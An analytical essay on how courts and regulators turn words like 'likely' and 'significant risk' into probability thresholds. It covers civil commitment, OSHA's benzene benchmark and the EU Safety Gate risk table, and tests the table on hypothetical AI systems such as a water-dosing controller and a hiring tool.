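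Washington's Supreme Court gave the most exact reading. The jury decides whether the probability of reoffending "exceeds 50 percent", not whether the person will reoffend, which keeps the size of the risk separate from the jury's confidence in it. Illinois judges require reoffending to be "much more likely than not" but refuse to reduce that to a formula. Massachusetts's highest court held that "likely" calls for "contextual, not statistical, analysis", and North Dakota's highest court wanted to prevent "a contest over percentage points".

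California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that the chance of harm need not be better than even, as long as there is "a serious and well-founded risk". Asylum law also uses the word "well-founded", and a refugee can qualify under it with a one-in-ten chance of persecution. In the California standard, the same word makes it easier for the state to lock someone up.

### The percentages jurors and judges have in mind

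Texas left "likely" undefined, so Knighton and colleagues surveyed jurors who had just applied the word in 14 commitment hearings in 2009 and 2010. All the hearings had ended in commitment, and 153 of the 168 jurors answered. The survey asked whether an offender with a 1% chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to commit one, then repeated the question for 15%, 25%, 50% and 75%.

More than half the jurors (53.6%) said yes at a 1% chance. The share rose to 81.7% at a 15% chance, 97.4% at 25%, and 100% at 50%.

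Jurors' thresholds were probably higher before the trial than these answers suggest. The questions started at 1%, which may have pulled the answers down. They also gave no time period, so one juror may have pictured the next year and another the rest of the offender's life. The jurors had also just voted to commit someone. Among those who had heard a low or moderately low risk score, 74.4% called a 1% chance "likely", compared with 31.4% of those who had heard a high one. Knighton and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which jurors who wanted to commit a low-scoring offender lowered their threshold for "likely" enough for him to meet it.

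They also suggest that jurors were thinking about how terrible the crime would be, and cite research in which people took a probability word to mean a higher number when the outcome was severe. If anything, that finding is evidence against their explanation, because a juror who takes "likely" to mean a higher number should be less willing to apply it to a 1% chance. It seems more plausible that the jurors were deciding whether they could accept the risk rather than whether the crime was likely.

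Other studies found somewhat higher thresholds. Scurich and Krauss (2014), in *The presumption of dangerousness in sexually violent predator commitment proceedings*, gave 190 mock jurors varying amounts of information about a case and calculated the level of risk at which they would commit someone. The average threshold was 31%. The amount of information did not affect the commitment rate, and most participants would commit a man after learning only that the state had referred him for a hearing.

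Judges also set different thresholds. In a 2003 study summarised by Knighton and colleagues, John Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges how high a risk of violence would justify committing a mentally ill patient for a short time. The average answer was 26%. About half the judges would commit at a risk of 8% or less, including a few at 1%, while about a quarter required 56%.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on all such percentages. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) asked 191 people, mostly students, to read descriptions of psychiatric patients. For each patient, participants estimated the probability of violence and said whether the patient was dangerous and whether treatment should be forced. Half used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with many small values, such as 1 in 1,000 and 2%, and a top category of "greater than 40%".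 The median threshold for calling a patient dangerous was 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, which in both cases was about 60% of the way along the scale.

Experience helped little. When 137 forensic clinicians did a shorter version of the task, the average estimate of the probability of violence was 41% among those using the first scale and 19% among those using the second, yet both groups judged about a third of the cases dangerous. Slovic and Monahan concluded that such estimates can be trusted to rank patients but not to measure how likely violence is.

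It is therefore safer to say that many people accept a probability well below 50% than to rely on 1%, 26% or 31%. None of these studies varied only the gravity of the feared harm, so they do not show that gravity lowered the threshold.

### What courts did with risk scores

Evidence about an offender's risk often comes from an actuarial instrument such as the Static-99. An evaluator scores the offender on factors such as age and previous offences, then reports how often past offenders with the same score committed new sexual offences. The rates available to experts in the Texas trials ranged from 5% to 52%, depending on the score and whether the follow-up lasted 5, 10 or 15 years.

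Courts have seldom let such a score decide a case, though it seems suited to a test like Washington's 50%. The Kansas Supreme Court held in 2011 that the state need not show any particular percentage. A low score counts against commitment, but other evidence can outweigh it. In 2012, a North Dakota court preferred one expert to another because he had "looked at and applied more than just the actuarial instruments". Virginia uses the score more narrowly. Evaluators must use the Static-99, and offenders above a set score go on to further clinical evaluation.

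Many experts use their own judgment to adjust the actuarial risk score. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, reviewed published appeals and found that experts almost always adjusted the score, and always upwards. Courts rarely objected. A study of 100 cases outside the courtroom found that clinicians' adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

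Scurich and Krauss then gave 362 mock jurors a case based on a real one in Minnesota and told them to commit the man only if the state had proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt. When the actuarial score and the expert's opinion both indicated low risk, 59% still voted to commit. When the score was low but the expert called the man high risk, without giving any reason, 85% did. When the score was high, the expert's opinion made no significant difference, with 92% voting to commit if the expert agreed with the score and 88% if the expert called the man low risk.

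### The cost-ratio formula

Decision theory offers a reason to accept a lower probability when the harm is worse. Judge Weinstein's comparison of the two possible errors in a criminal trial works for detention too. Let C be the cost of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and H the cost of releasing someone who does. Detention then has the lower expected cost when the probability of a new crime, p, is high enough:

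p > C / (C + H)

If a needless detention counts as 3 units of harm and a new sexual crime as 12, the threshold for detention is a 3 / (3 + 12), or 20%, chance of reoffending. If 100 men each have a 25% chance, detaining them all means 75 needless detentions, or 225 units of harm, while releasing them all means 25 crimes, or 300 units, so detention is better. At a 15% chance, detention does 255 units of harm and release 180, so they should go free. If a crime counts as 297 units instead of 12, the threshold falls to 1%.

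The formula assumes that detention prevents every crime and that detaining someone who would have reoffended does no harm. If detention does harm C in every case, the threshold becomes C / H, which is 25% in the first example. The difference between the two thresholds shrinks as H grows.

The formula can be worked backwards from a threshold to find how bad one error is assumed to be relative to the other. A 1% threshold makes sense only if a new crime is 99 times as bad as a needless detention. At 31%, the ratio is about 2.2. For asylum, a 10% threshold implies that returning someone to persecution is nine times as bad as protecting someone who would have been safe. The 50% threshold for withholding implies that the two errors are equally bad, which few people would defend when the persecution may be fatal. The formula is more useful for choosing or criticising a threshold than for describing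 how the Supreme Court arrived at one.

Critics can object that if the required probability falls as the harm grows, it approaches zero for the gravest harms, and "likely" stops excluding anyone. Knighton and colleagues raise this worry about Texas, where 3.2% of released sexual offenders faced a new sexual charge within about five years. If 1% is "likely", the average offender qualifies, although the law exists to pick out the most dangerous. A severity-first reading of the EU AI Act's "significant risk" could run into the same problem. The legal scholar Fredrick Vars argues that, of the states' definitions, only Illinois's "much more likely than not" would satisfy the Constitution.

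The reply is that the formula gives equal weight to C, the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and indefinite detention is a grave harm too. At a 1% risk, the state would detain 99 people who would never have reoffended for each one who would. Anyone who thinks the harm to those 99 matters will set C higher, which raises the threshold. A fixed percentage also implies a comparison of harms, since a 50% rule treats wrongful detention and wrongful release as equally bad, however terrible the crime.

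This reply works only if the decision-maker gives proper weight to both the harm to possible victims and the harm of needless detention. Jurors hear about the offender's past victims in detail, but the people they might detain needlessly are hard to picture, and Texas did not let its jurors learn what commitment involved. A legislature can limit the effect of this imbalance by writing a minimum probability into the statute, as Iowa's did with "more likely than not". But jurors still have to apply that minimum to the evidence, and most of Scurich and Krauss's mock jurors voted to commit a man whom both assessments had placed at low risk.

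## The benzene decision and the one-in-a-thousand reading of "significant risk"

Since the 1980s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has treated a danger as a "significant risk" if it would kill at least 1 in 1,000 exposed workers over a working life. OSHA took that figure from an example in the Supreme Court's benzene opinion, not from a statute. The requirement that a risk be "significant" came from the same opinion.

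### How "safe" came to mean free of "significant risk"

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let the Secretary of Labor set binding limits on workplace hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) drafts and enforces these limits. The Act describes such a limit as "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, the limit must also ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even from exposure throughout a working life.

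Benzene, an industrial solvent also found in petrol, causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut its limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) of air to 1 ppm. Most of its evidence came from workers exposed to much higher levels. At two Ohio factories, researchers had found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, compared with an expected 1.4, but benzene levels there had at times reached hundreds of ppm. A study by Dow Chemical found three deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, at exposures that apparently never exceeded 9 ppm. All three had probably handled other suspect chemicals too.

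OSHA said this was too little evidence to draw a dose-response curve, which shows how risk rises with exposure. It instead presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proves otherwise, and set the limit as low as it thought companies could manage. It estimated that the new limit would cost about $266 million in equipment and at least $187 million in first-year running costs, and would reduce the exposure of some 35,000 workers.

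In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court threw out the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He concluded that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm, and that OSHA must find such a risk before it sets a limit. He feared that without this requirement, the agency could impose enormous costs over any of the thousands of chemicals suspected of causing cancer.

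### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Stevens wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA should decide in the first instance what counts as significant. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant, but wrote that "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant" if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal.

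Stevens's first example gives the risk per drink of water, while his second gives the risk from regular exposure of unstated length. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 204,000 drinks, so a risk of one in a billion per drink comes to about 1 in 4,900 over a lifetime. Over a lifetime, the two risks differ by a factor of about five, rather than the factor of a million that his figures suggest.

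OSHA had already rejected an industry witness's estimate that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is 1 death per 90,000 workers a year, or about 1 in 2,000 over 45 years. Even the industry's figure was about half the 1-in-1,000 risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. Neither side made this comparison, because nobody had yet settled whether to measure the risk per year or over a working lifetime.

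Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains these examples. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk but would also have required it to weigh costs against benefits. Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the agency. Appeals courts have still followed Stevens, because they read a footnote in a 1981 case about cotton dust as a majority's endorsement of his test. In that case the Court also held that OSHA need not show that a limit's benefits justify its costs.

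Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent that three colleagues joined, called the significant-risk test "a fabrication" with no basis in the Act. He argued that Congress had already chosen the test for toxic materials, which was to protect every employee as far as feasible. He also objected that, in practice, scientists may know that a chemical kills without knowing how often. An agency that must then prove a "significant" risk can either do nothing, which leaves workers to bear the uncertainty, or present guesswork as an estimate.

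Stevens replied that OSHA had not shown an estimate to be impossible but had refused to rely on one, partly because it believed only absolute safety was acceptable. He also let the agency err on the side of overprotection when it interpreted data, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

Later events partly support both of them. In 1987 OSHA estimated that exposure to 10 ppm for 45 years would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it set the limit at 1 ppm again. An estimate was possible, as Stevens had suspected. But for seven years the law had allowed exposure to 10 ppm, which OSHA now considered almost a hundred times as risky as the one-in-a-thousand example.

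### From an example to a benchmark

OSHA had also limited workers' exposure to arsenic without estimating the degree of risk, and the appeals court hearing the industry's challenge held the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on benzene. The agency then estimated the risk, as OSHA (1983) explained, and the court upheld the arsenic limit in 1984.

By 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had observed that OSHA seemed to treat Stevens's second example "as a policy norm", at least in that it felt bound to regulate any risk that high. The remark appears in a footnote to Judge Fay's opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992). OSHA also supplied the period that Stevens had left out. The Act refers to exposure over a "working life", which the agency takes to be the 45 years from age 20 to 65.

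Its 2006 rule on hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer in people who breathe it, illustrates the method. OSHA relied mainly on records from two chromate factories. In Baltimore, 122 of 2,357 workers had died of lung cancer, and in Painesville, Ohio, 51 of 482. Old air measurements and job histories allowed researchers to estimate each worker's cumulative exposure, which is the concentration multiplied by the years spent breathing it. They compared deaths at different cumulative exposures with the number expected in the general population, and fitted a line:

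Relative risk = 1 + k × (concentration × years)

Here k is the proportional increase in lung cancer deaths for each unit of cumulative exposure. OSHA applied the line to an imaginary worker exposed at a constant level for 45 years. For each year of age, it calculated the chance of still being alive and then dying of lung cancer, added these up, and subtracted the chance for someone with no exposure at work. The results in OSHA (2006) include these:

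| Chromium in the air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years |
|---|---|
| 52 (the old limit) | 101 to 351 |
| 20 | 41 to 164 |
| 5 (the new limit) | 10 to 45 |
| 1 | 2.1 to 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 to 4.6 |

The lower figures come from the Ohio data and the higher ones from Baltimore. At the new limit, a worker accumulates 5 × 45 = 225 units of exposure, and the lower estimate for that exposure is 10 deaths per 1,000. A tenth of that exposure gives about 1 death per 1,000, which matches the bottom row.

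The risk at the old limit was at least a hundred times the 1 in 1,000 benchmark, so OSHA could easily find it significant. The risk at the new limit is still at least ten times the benchmark, because OSHA did not think the affected industries could feasibly go below 5 micrograms. The agency uses the benchmark to decide whether it may act, and the limit it then sets can leave workers facing a higher risk than 1 in 1,000.

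### Stricter numbers for the public

Other US regulators use much lower figures. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up contaminated land, it generally aims for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for an exposed person. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about carcinogens unless the exposure poses "no significant risk". State regulations define that as at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime.

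California's threshold for "significant" risk is thus a hundredth of OSHA's, and it covers a longer period and includes non-fatal cancers. The thresholds differ because the public includes children and sick people, and because a warning label costs less than rebuilding a factory. To choose a number, a regulator has to consider who bears the risk and what the law requires companies to do about it, since the word "significant" doesn't imply a particular number and one taken from another statute may not fit.

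### The rule that covered 428 chemicals

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 rules on individual substances, and said that at this pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use. It therefore proposed several hundred limits at once, drawing on the recommendations of a private association of industrial hygienists. The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits and set 164 new ones, and OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

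Industry groups challenged the rule as unsupported, and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, challenged it as too weak. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the whole rule. The court accepted that OSHA could combine many chemicals in one rule, but held that each limit needed its own supporting evidence. For most of the limits, the agency had summarised some studies and declared the risk significant without estimating its size. The limit for bismuth telluride seemed to be based on a single study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration.

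OSHA argued that mathematical models of risk existed mainly for carcinogens, but Fay pointed out that the agency had estimated the harm from lead and cotton dust in earlier rules. OSHA did have figures for the carcinogens in the package, and they showed that its new limits would still leave 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers from carbon tetrachloride and 40 per 1,000 from vinyl bromide. The agency called both risks significant, and its only explanation for not setting lower limits was a lack of time and staff.

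From March 1993 OSHA enforced only the older limits, according to *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a staff training page from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Most of those limits come from 1968 recommendations. The AFL-CIO's Margaret Seminario, whose side had formally won, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the court should have left the uncontroversial limits in force.

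### What slowed OSHA down

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. Its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) says they took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The rule on 428 chemicals was the fastest. A GAO director told a Senate committee that about a quarter took ten years or more, and EHS Today's *GAO Chief* puts OSHA's average at 50% longer than the EPA's.

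The 1 in 1,000 figure probably didn't cause OSHA's slow rulemaking. Standards on physical dangers such as scaffolding and machinery need no dose-response curve, yet they took eight and a half years on average, compared with six years and four months for health standards. Part of the gap may reflect deadlines, which Congress and the courts imposed more often on health standards. The 14 rules on particular substances in GAO's list averaged about 5.9 years, and the second benzene rule took 4.2. Where OSHA had good data, as with chromium, the risk at the old limit was so far above the benchmark that one several times stricter or looser would have led to the same finding.

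The objection to the burden of evidence is stronger. OSHA officials told GAO that the benzene decision had in effect created "a standard of medical and scientific certainty", and that staff put inordinate effort into gathering data. Stevens had written that the agency needed nothing "approaching scientific certainty". But Congress told courts to uphold an OSHA standard only if "substantial evidence" supports it, a stricter test than most agencies face, and the 1992 ruling showed that a rule with thin support could be struck down. Several experts told GAO that losing in court had made the agency try to protect its rules from any future challenge.

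OSHA concluded that it could not meet this burden for dust in cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance, but OSHA found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that a lower limit could substantially reduce, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. It required medical checks on workers instead of setting a new limit. Stevens had recommended such monitoring as a backstop because it protects vulnerable workers while producing the data needed to justify a stricter limit.

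The EPA's experience with air pollution suggests that shifting the burden of proof helps. Congress listed 187 hazardous pollutants in the Clean Air Act and told the agency to base its first limits on available technology, so the EPA does not have to prove that each pollutant is dangerous. California went further and made businesses prove that an exposure poses "no significant risk", which it defines with a far stricter number than OSHA's. The state has since published safe levels for about 300 chemicals. Companies have reason to welcome these levels because they make that proof easier.

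The burden of proving risk explains only part of the delay. OSHA must also show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology and money to comply. It often needs their permission to visit the workplaces it studies, and a survey takes at least a year to prepare and clear. Politics also contributed. In the late 1990s, nearly 50 staff, rather than the usual five, worked on a single rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, which Congress then cancelled. The average time to issue a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, although the benzene decision applied throughout. GAO's data begin after that decision, so they cannot show how much it slowed the agency.

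### Who interprets the words after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under a doctrine called Chevron deference, named after the 1984 case that established it. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and they still defer to the agency on questions of fact.

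The change would matter less for the benzene decision, because Stevens wrote before Chevron and expressly declined to defer to OSHA's reading of the Act. The 1992 court, however, relied on Chevron when it allowed OSHA to combine hundreds of chemicals in one rule, so a court today would have to settle that point itself.

The fate of the 1 in 1,000 benchmark is less clear. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion through flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". The workplace safety law uses "reasonably necessary or appropriate". Stevens had also accepted that calling a given level of risk "significant" is largely a policy judgment. OSHA could therefore argue that it may choose the number within limits set by the courts. An opponent could answer that "significant risk" is the Court's phrase, so judges should say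 what it means.

A federal agency that put a number on "significant risk" in a future AI statute would face the same argument. It would have a stronger defense if Congress had expressly told it to define the term. *Loper Bright* does not apply to the EU, and state courts decide for themselves how far to defer to state agencies on state laws such as California's.

### Dose and response

A benchmark of 1 in 1,000 is useful only if someone can estimate the risk to compare with it. For benzene and chromium, inspectors could measure the concentration in the air and researchers could count the deaths. Factories had kept records of who worked where and for how long. The chemicals also stayed the same, so deaths among people who started work in the 1940s could help set a limit for workers decades later.

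Few harms from AI come with the kind of evidence OSHA had on benzene. Driverless cars come closest, because companies can count crashes per mile. For a chatbot suspected of worsening delusions, the natural measure of dose is hours of conversation, but people who are already unwell may talk to it more. The benzene studies didn't have this problem, since leukemia doesn't lead people to work with benzene. The chatbot may also change several times before a study of it is finished. For an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, there are no past deaths to extrapolate from, which is also a problem for anyone proposing numerical risk limits for AI. OSHA could extrapolate from heavy exposure to light exposure because it had good reason to think that less benzene meant less leukemia. Nobody has established a comparable relationship between the computing power used to train a model and the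 number of people it is likely to harm.

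## The European table for deciding whether a product poses a "serious risk"

European product inspectors often have to judge the danger of a toy or an appliance before it has hurt anyone, so they can't rely on a count of deaths, as OSHA could with benzene. They imagine an accident, estimate the chance of each step leading to it, and look up the result in a table to decide whether the risk is "serious." Many of the authorities that use this table will also enforce the EU AI Act.

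The General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) defines a "serious risk" as one "considered to require rapid intervention" by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. This definition gives inspectors little help in deciding which risks require rapid intervention, so the table has to provide the criteria.

The method comes from *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417*, which set guidelines for Safety Gate (then called RAPEX), the system national authorities use to warn one another about dangerous non-food products. In December 2024, the binding *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* replaced those guidelines. It kept the table but dropped the worked examples, so the older guidelines still show most clearly how the method works.

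### From an accident to a risk level

An authority starts by writing a harm scenario, in which the product has a defect, the defect causes an accident and the accident hurts someone. It may divide the scenario into as many as five steps. It then grades the injury on four levels:

1. First aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely.
2. The person may have to visit a hospital but not stay there, and more or less recovers within six months.
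3. The person normally needs a hospital stay, and the effects last more than six months or are permanent.
4. The injury could be fatal, or leaves the person more than about 10% disabled.

Next, the authority gives each step a probability and multiplies them. The result is the chance that the whole scenario happens during the product's foreseeable lifetime. The table converts that chance and the severity into a risk level:

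| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10 to 50% | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
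| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If a product has several scenarios, its risk level is the highest among them. In one of the guidelines' examples, a folding chair is rated high risk because it has a 1 in 6,000 chance of severing a finger, although its 1 in 500 chance of lightly pinching one is only a low risk.

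From level 2 to level 4, the table treats each level of injury as ten times worse than the one before. A risk becomes "serious" at a probability of 1 in 100 for a level 2 injury, 1 in 1,000 for level 3 and 1 in 10,000 for level 4. This is close to the expected harm formula, with a death (level 4) weighing as much as 100 injuries that heal within six months (level 2). But a minor injury (level 1) never makes a product a serious risk, even if it is certain to happen. For deaths, the threshold is a tenth of OSHA's 1 in 1,000, although OSHA counts risk over a 45-year career and the EU counts it over the life of a product, which for a toy may be a few years.

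### The socket protector

The guidelines' most instructive example is a plastic cover that parents push into an electrical socket to keep small children from poking things into it. The holes for the plug are too narrow, so the pins stick, and pulling out the plug can pull out the cover as well. The guidelines break the fatal scenario into seven steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pulling out the plug removes the protector | 9 in 10 |
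| The parent does not notice | 1 in 10 |
| A child is playing with a thin metal object | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody is watching the child | 1 in 2 |
| The child pushes the object into the socket | 3 in 10 |
| The object touches a live part | 1 in 2 |
| The shock kills the child | 1 in 4 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 27 in 160,000, or about 1 in 5,900. A fatal injury is level 4, and at this probability that means the protector poses a serious risk.

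If the assessor thinks that nobody is watching the child a quarter of the time instead of half, the probability falls to about 1 in 11,900 and the risk drops from serious to high. Halving the probability of any other step has the same effect.

The guidelines also estimate the risk from a socket with no protector at 3 in 80,000. This is high rather than serious, because they assume that the child is unwatched only 1 time in 100. They assume less supervision when a faulty protector is fitted, presumably because parents relax when they believe a socket is safe. If the same 1 in 100 applied to the socket with the faulty protector, its risk would be about 1 in 296,000, or medium, so the product's legal status depends on a guess about how closely parents watch their children.

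For this reason, the guidelines recommended a sensitivity check. An assessor who was unsure of a figure should try higher and lower ones, and could choose the higher risk level if the result changed easily. In the guidelines' example, a decorative candle containing seeds has a 0.675% chance of starting a fire whose fumes kill someone. Cutting the chance that anyone inhales the fumes from 5% to 0.1% reduces the overall probability to about 1 in 7,400, which is still a serious risk. A further tenfold cut lowers the rating to high. The socket protector's rating would have changed more easily. The 2024 regulation does not include the check.

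The European method limits scenarios to five steps because each step can reduce the probability considerably. Splitting a step in two makes no difference if the estimates are right, but an assessor who gives every step an even chance will get 1 in 32 with five steps and 1 in 128 with seven. Small disagreements also multiply. If one assessor's figure is twice another's at each of five steps, their results differ by a factor of 32, which is enough to move the product at least one row in the table.

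Multiplying is also correct only if each probability is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. A child may be more likely to push something into a socket when nobody is watching, in which case a figure for children in general would be too low.

### What authorities do with the table

Authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, the most since it began in 2003 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). They sent 2,117 in 2022 and 4,137 in 2024 (European Commission, *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024*, 2025). The Commission credits stronger enforcement for the increase. The consumer organisation BEUC cautioned that it is impossible to tell from such statistics whether products have become less safe or authorities have checked more of them (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

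The Commission's announcement sorts the alerts by product and type of danger. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) uses the same four risk labels, so its figures allow a rough comparison of risk levels. Its *Product Safety Database report 2024 to 2025* lists 1,418 notifications, of which 335 were serious, 173 high, 114 medium and 143 low. Another 33 were inconclusive, and 620 had no level because authorities don't have to give one when they submit a notification.

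Many EU alerts don't need the table. Cosmetics made up 36% of the 2025 total, and almost eight in ten of those alerts, or more than a quarter of all alerts, concerned a single banned fragrance. Under the 2024 regulation, authorities presume a serious risk when a product contains a banned chemical, and they may send the alert without an individual risk assessment. If a laboratory finds the fragrance in a shampoo, nobody has to estimate how many customers it would harm. The same rule covers toys with small parts meant for children under three, highly flammable children's nightwear, and any product the company has already recalled voluntarily.

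The broadest presumption covers products linked to "probable" harm of level 3 or 4 when users cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves. The faulty socket protector would probably qualify, since parents may not notice that it has come out. Although the table has eight bands of probability, this presumption has no numerical threshold, and the regulation doesn't define "probable". The regulation also doesn't explain how a company could rebut any of the presumptions. A letter from the German retail federation HDE, *Delegierte Verordnung (EU) 2024/3173 vom 27. August 2024* (2025), calls the result a "Fiktion", which in German law usually means a conclusion that nobody can rebut.

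The Commission hoped a common method would reduce disagreement between countries, because earlier methods had led to "diverging results". It accepted in its 2019 guidelines that assessors could still reach different conclusions. In *A review of product safety regulations in the European Union*, Ruohonen (2022) found that leaving enforcement to national authorities had partly preserved the historical differences between them.

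Since 2024, an authority that disagrees with another's risk level must give details of its own assessment. But an authority that acts on an alert may simply be relying on the first country's judgment, so the 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025 are poor evidence that authorities would independently reach the same level. Writing out the steps of an assessment at least helps authorities find where they differ. For example, two inspectors who disagree about the socket protector could see that they agree about the electrical hazard but not about how parents would behave.

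### The link to the AI Act

For AI built into products such as toys and lifts, the AI Act normally leaves enforcement to the authorities that already check those products. Article 79 of the Act also uses product law to define when an AI system "presents a risk". The system must meet the definition of a "product presenting a risk" in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and the risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights. That definition requires the potential harm to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose or its normal or foreseeable use, but it sets no numerical threshold.

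The test in Article 79 of the AI Act for whether a system presents a risk is separate from the Act's "high-risk" category, which depends mainly on what a system is for, and from the "high" level in the Safety Gate table. It is also easier to meet than "serious risk". An authority with good reason to suspect a risk under Article 79 must evaluate the system, and can order the company to correct or withdraw it if the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

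The table applies when an authority has to decide whether the risk is serious. The 2024 regulation covers products subject to Regulation 2019/1020, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. The table fits dangers to health and safety directly, but authorities must adapt it for other public interests, according to the aims of the law concerned. The regulation's examples of such interests include the environment, property and public security but not fundamental rights, though the list is open-ended. The Commission said in March 2026 that it would revise the market surveillance rules in a European Product Act later that year.

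### Testing the table on a waterworks

Suppose a town uses an AI system to control the dose of caustic soda in its drinking water. Waterworks add small amounts to make water less acidic, but a large dose causes severe burns. An authority might estimate a 1 in 5 chance that a sensor fails during the system's lifetime, a 1 in 10 chance that the system responds with a huge overdose, a 1 in 100 chance that the alarm fails, a 1 in 4 chance that staff notice too late, and a 1 in 2 chance that people then die. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 40,000 chance of death, which is a high risk but not a serious one.

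If the accident would kill 20 people, the expected number of deaths per system is 20 in 40,000, or 0.0005. That is about three times the figure for one socket protector, yet the protector gets the higher risk level. The table's severity scale stops at level 4, so one death and 20 deaths get the same severity rating. If the probability is below 1 in a million, the table gives a low risk level even to a disaster that would kill a whole city. An authority could avoid this result by presuming a serious risk on the ground that residents cannot protect themselves, but it would first have to call the deaths "probable".

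If the alarm relies on the same broken sensor as the AI system, it will almost certainly fail too. Treating its failure as certain, instead of 1 in 100, raises the overall probability to 1 in 400, which makes the risk serious. Safeguards on AI systems often share a weakness like this, and an assessor who multiplies their separate failure rates will greatly underestimate the risk.

The 2019 guidelines also assume that unforeseen scenarios always have a very low probability. That is reasonable for a hammer, which people have used for thousands of years, but a new AI system may behave in ways that neither its developer nor the authority has foreseen.

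Software also makes it unclear what counts as one product. The table uses the probability of harm over the lifetime of a single item. The 2019 guidelines excluded the number of items sold from that probability, although authorities could consider it when deciding how to respond. A chatbot has one model and millions of users. The chatbot in the earlier example seriously harms someone in 1 of every 10 million conversations. If that harm is fatal, the risk is low when counted over one conversation. For a user who holds 1,000 conversations a year for two years, the probability is 1 in 5,000 and the risk is serious. The regulation does not specify which count to use.

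### Testing it on a hiring tool

Discrimination is harder to fit into the table. For example, an authority might estimate a 40% chance that a recruitment tool that ranks CVs marks down applicants over 50 for reasons unrelated to the job. If it does, a qualified older applicant has a 10% chance of missing the shortlist as a result. There is a 90% chance that no recruiter corrects the mistake, and a 25% chance that the applicant would otherwise have been hired. Multiplying these figures gives each such applicant a 0.9% chance of wrongly losing a job, or about 1 in 111.

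At that probability, the table gives a low risk for level 1 harm, a high risk for level 2 and a serious risk for levels 3 and 4. The 2024 regulation has a separate severity scale for harms other than injury, based on how reversible the harm is and whether reversing it takes a specialist. Someone who finds an equally good job within weeks may have suffered level 1 harm. Someone who has to hire a lawyer might be at level 2, and someone who never works again at level 3 or 4. Authorities that agree on every probability could still choose different severity levels, and so disagree about whether the risk is low or serious.

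The 0.9% figure also averages two possible outcomes. If 1,000 qualified older people apply, there is a 40% chance that the tool is biased and about 22 of them lose a job because of it, and a 60% chance that it is unbiased and none do. The chance that it harms at least one person is therefore about 40%, which is two rows higher in the table.

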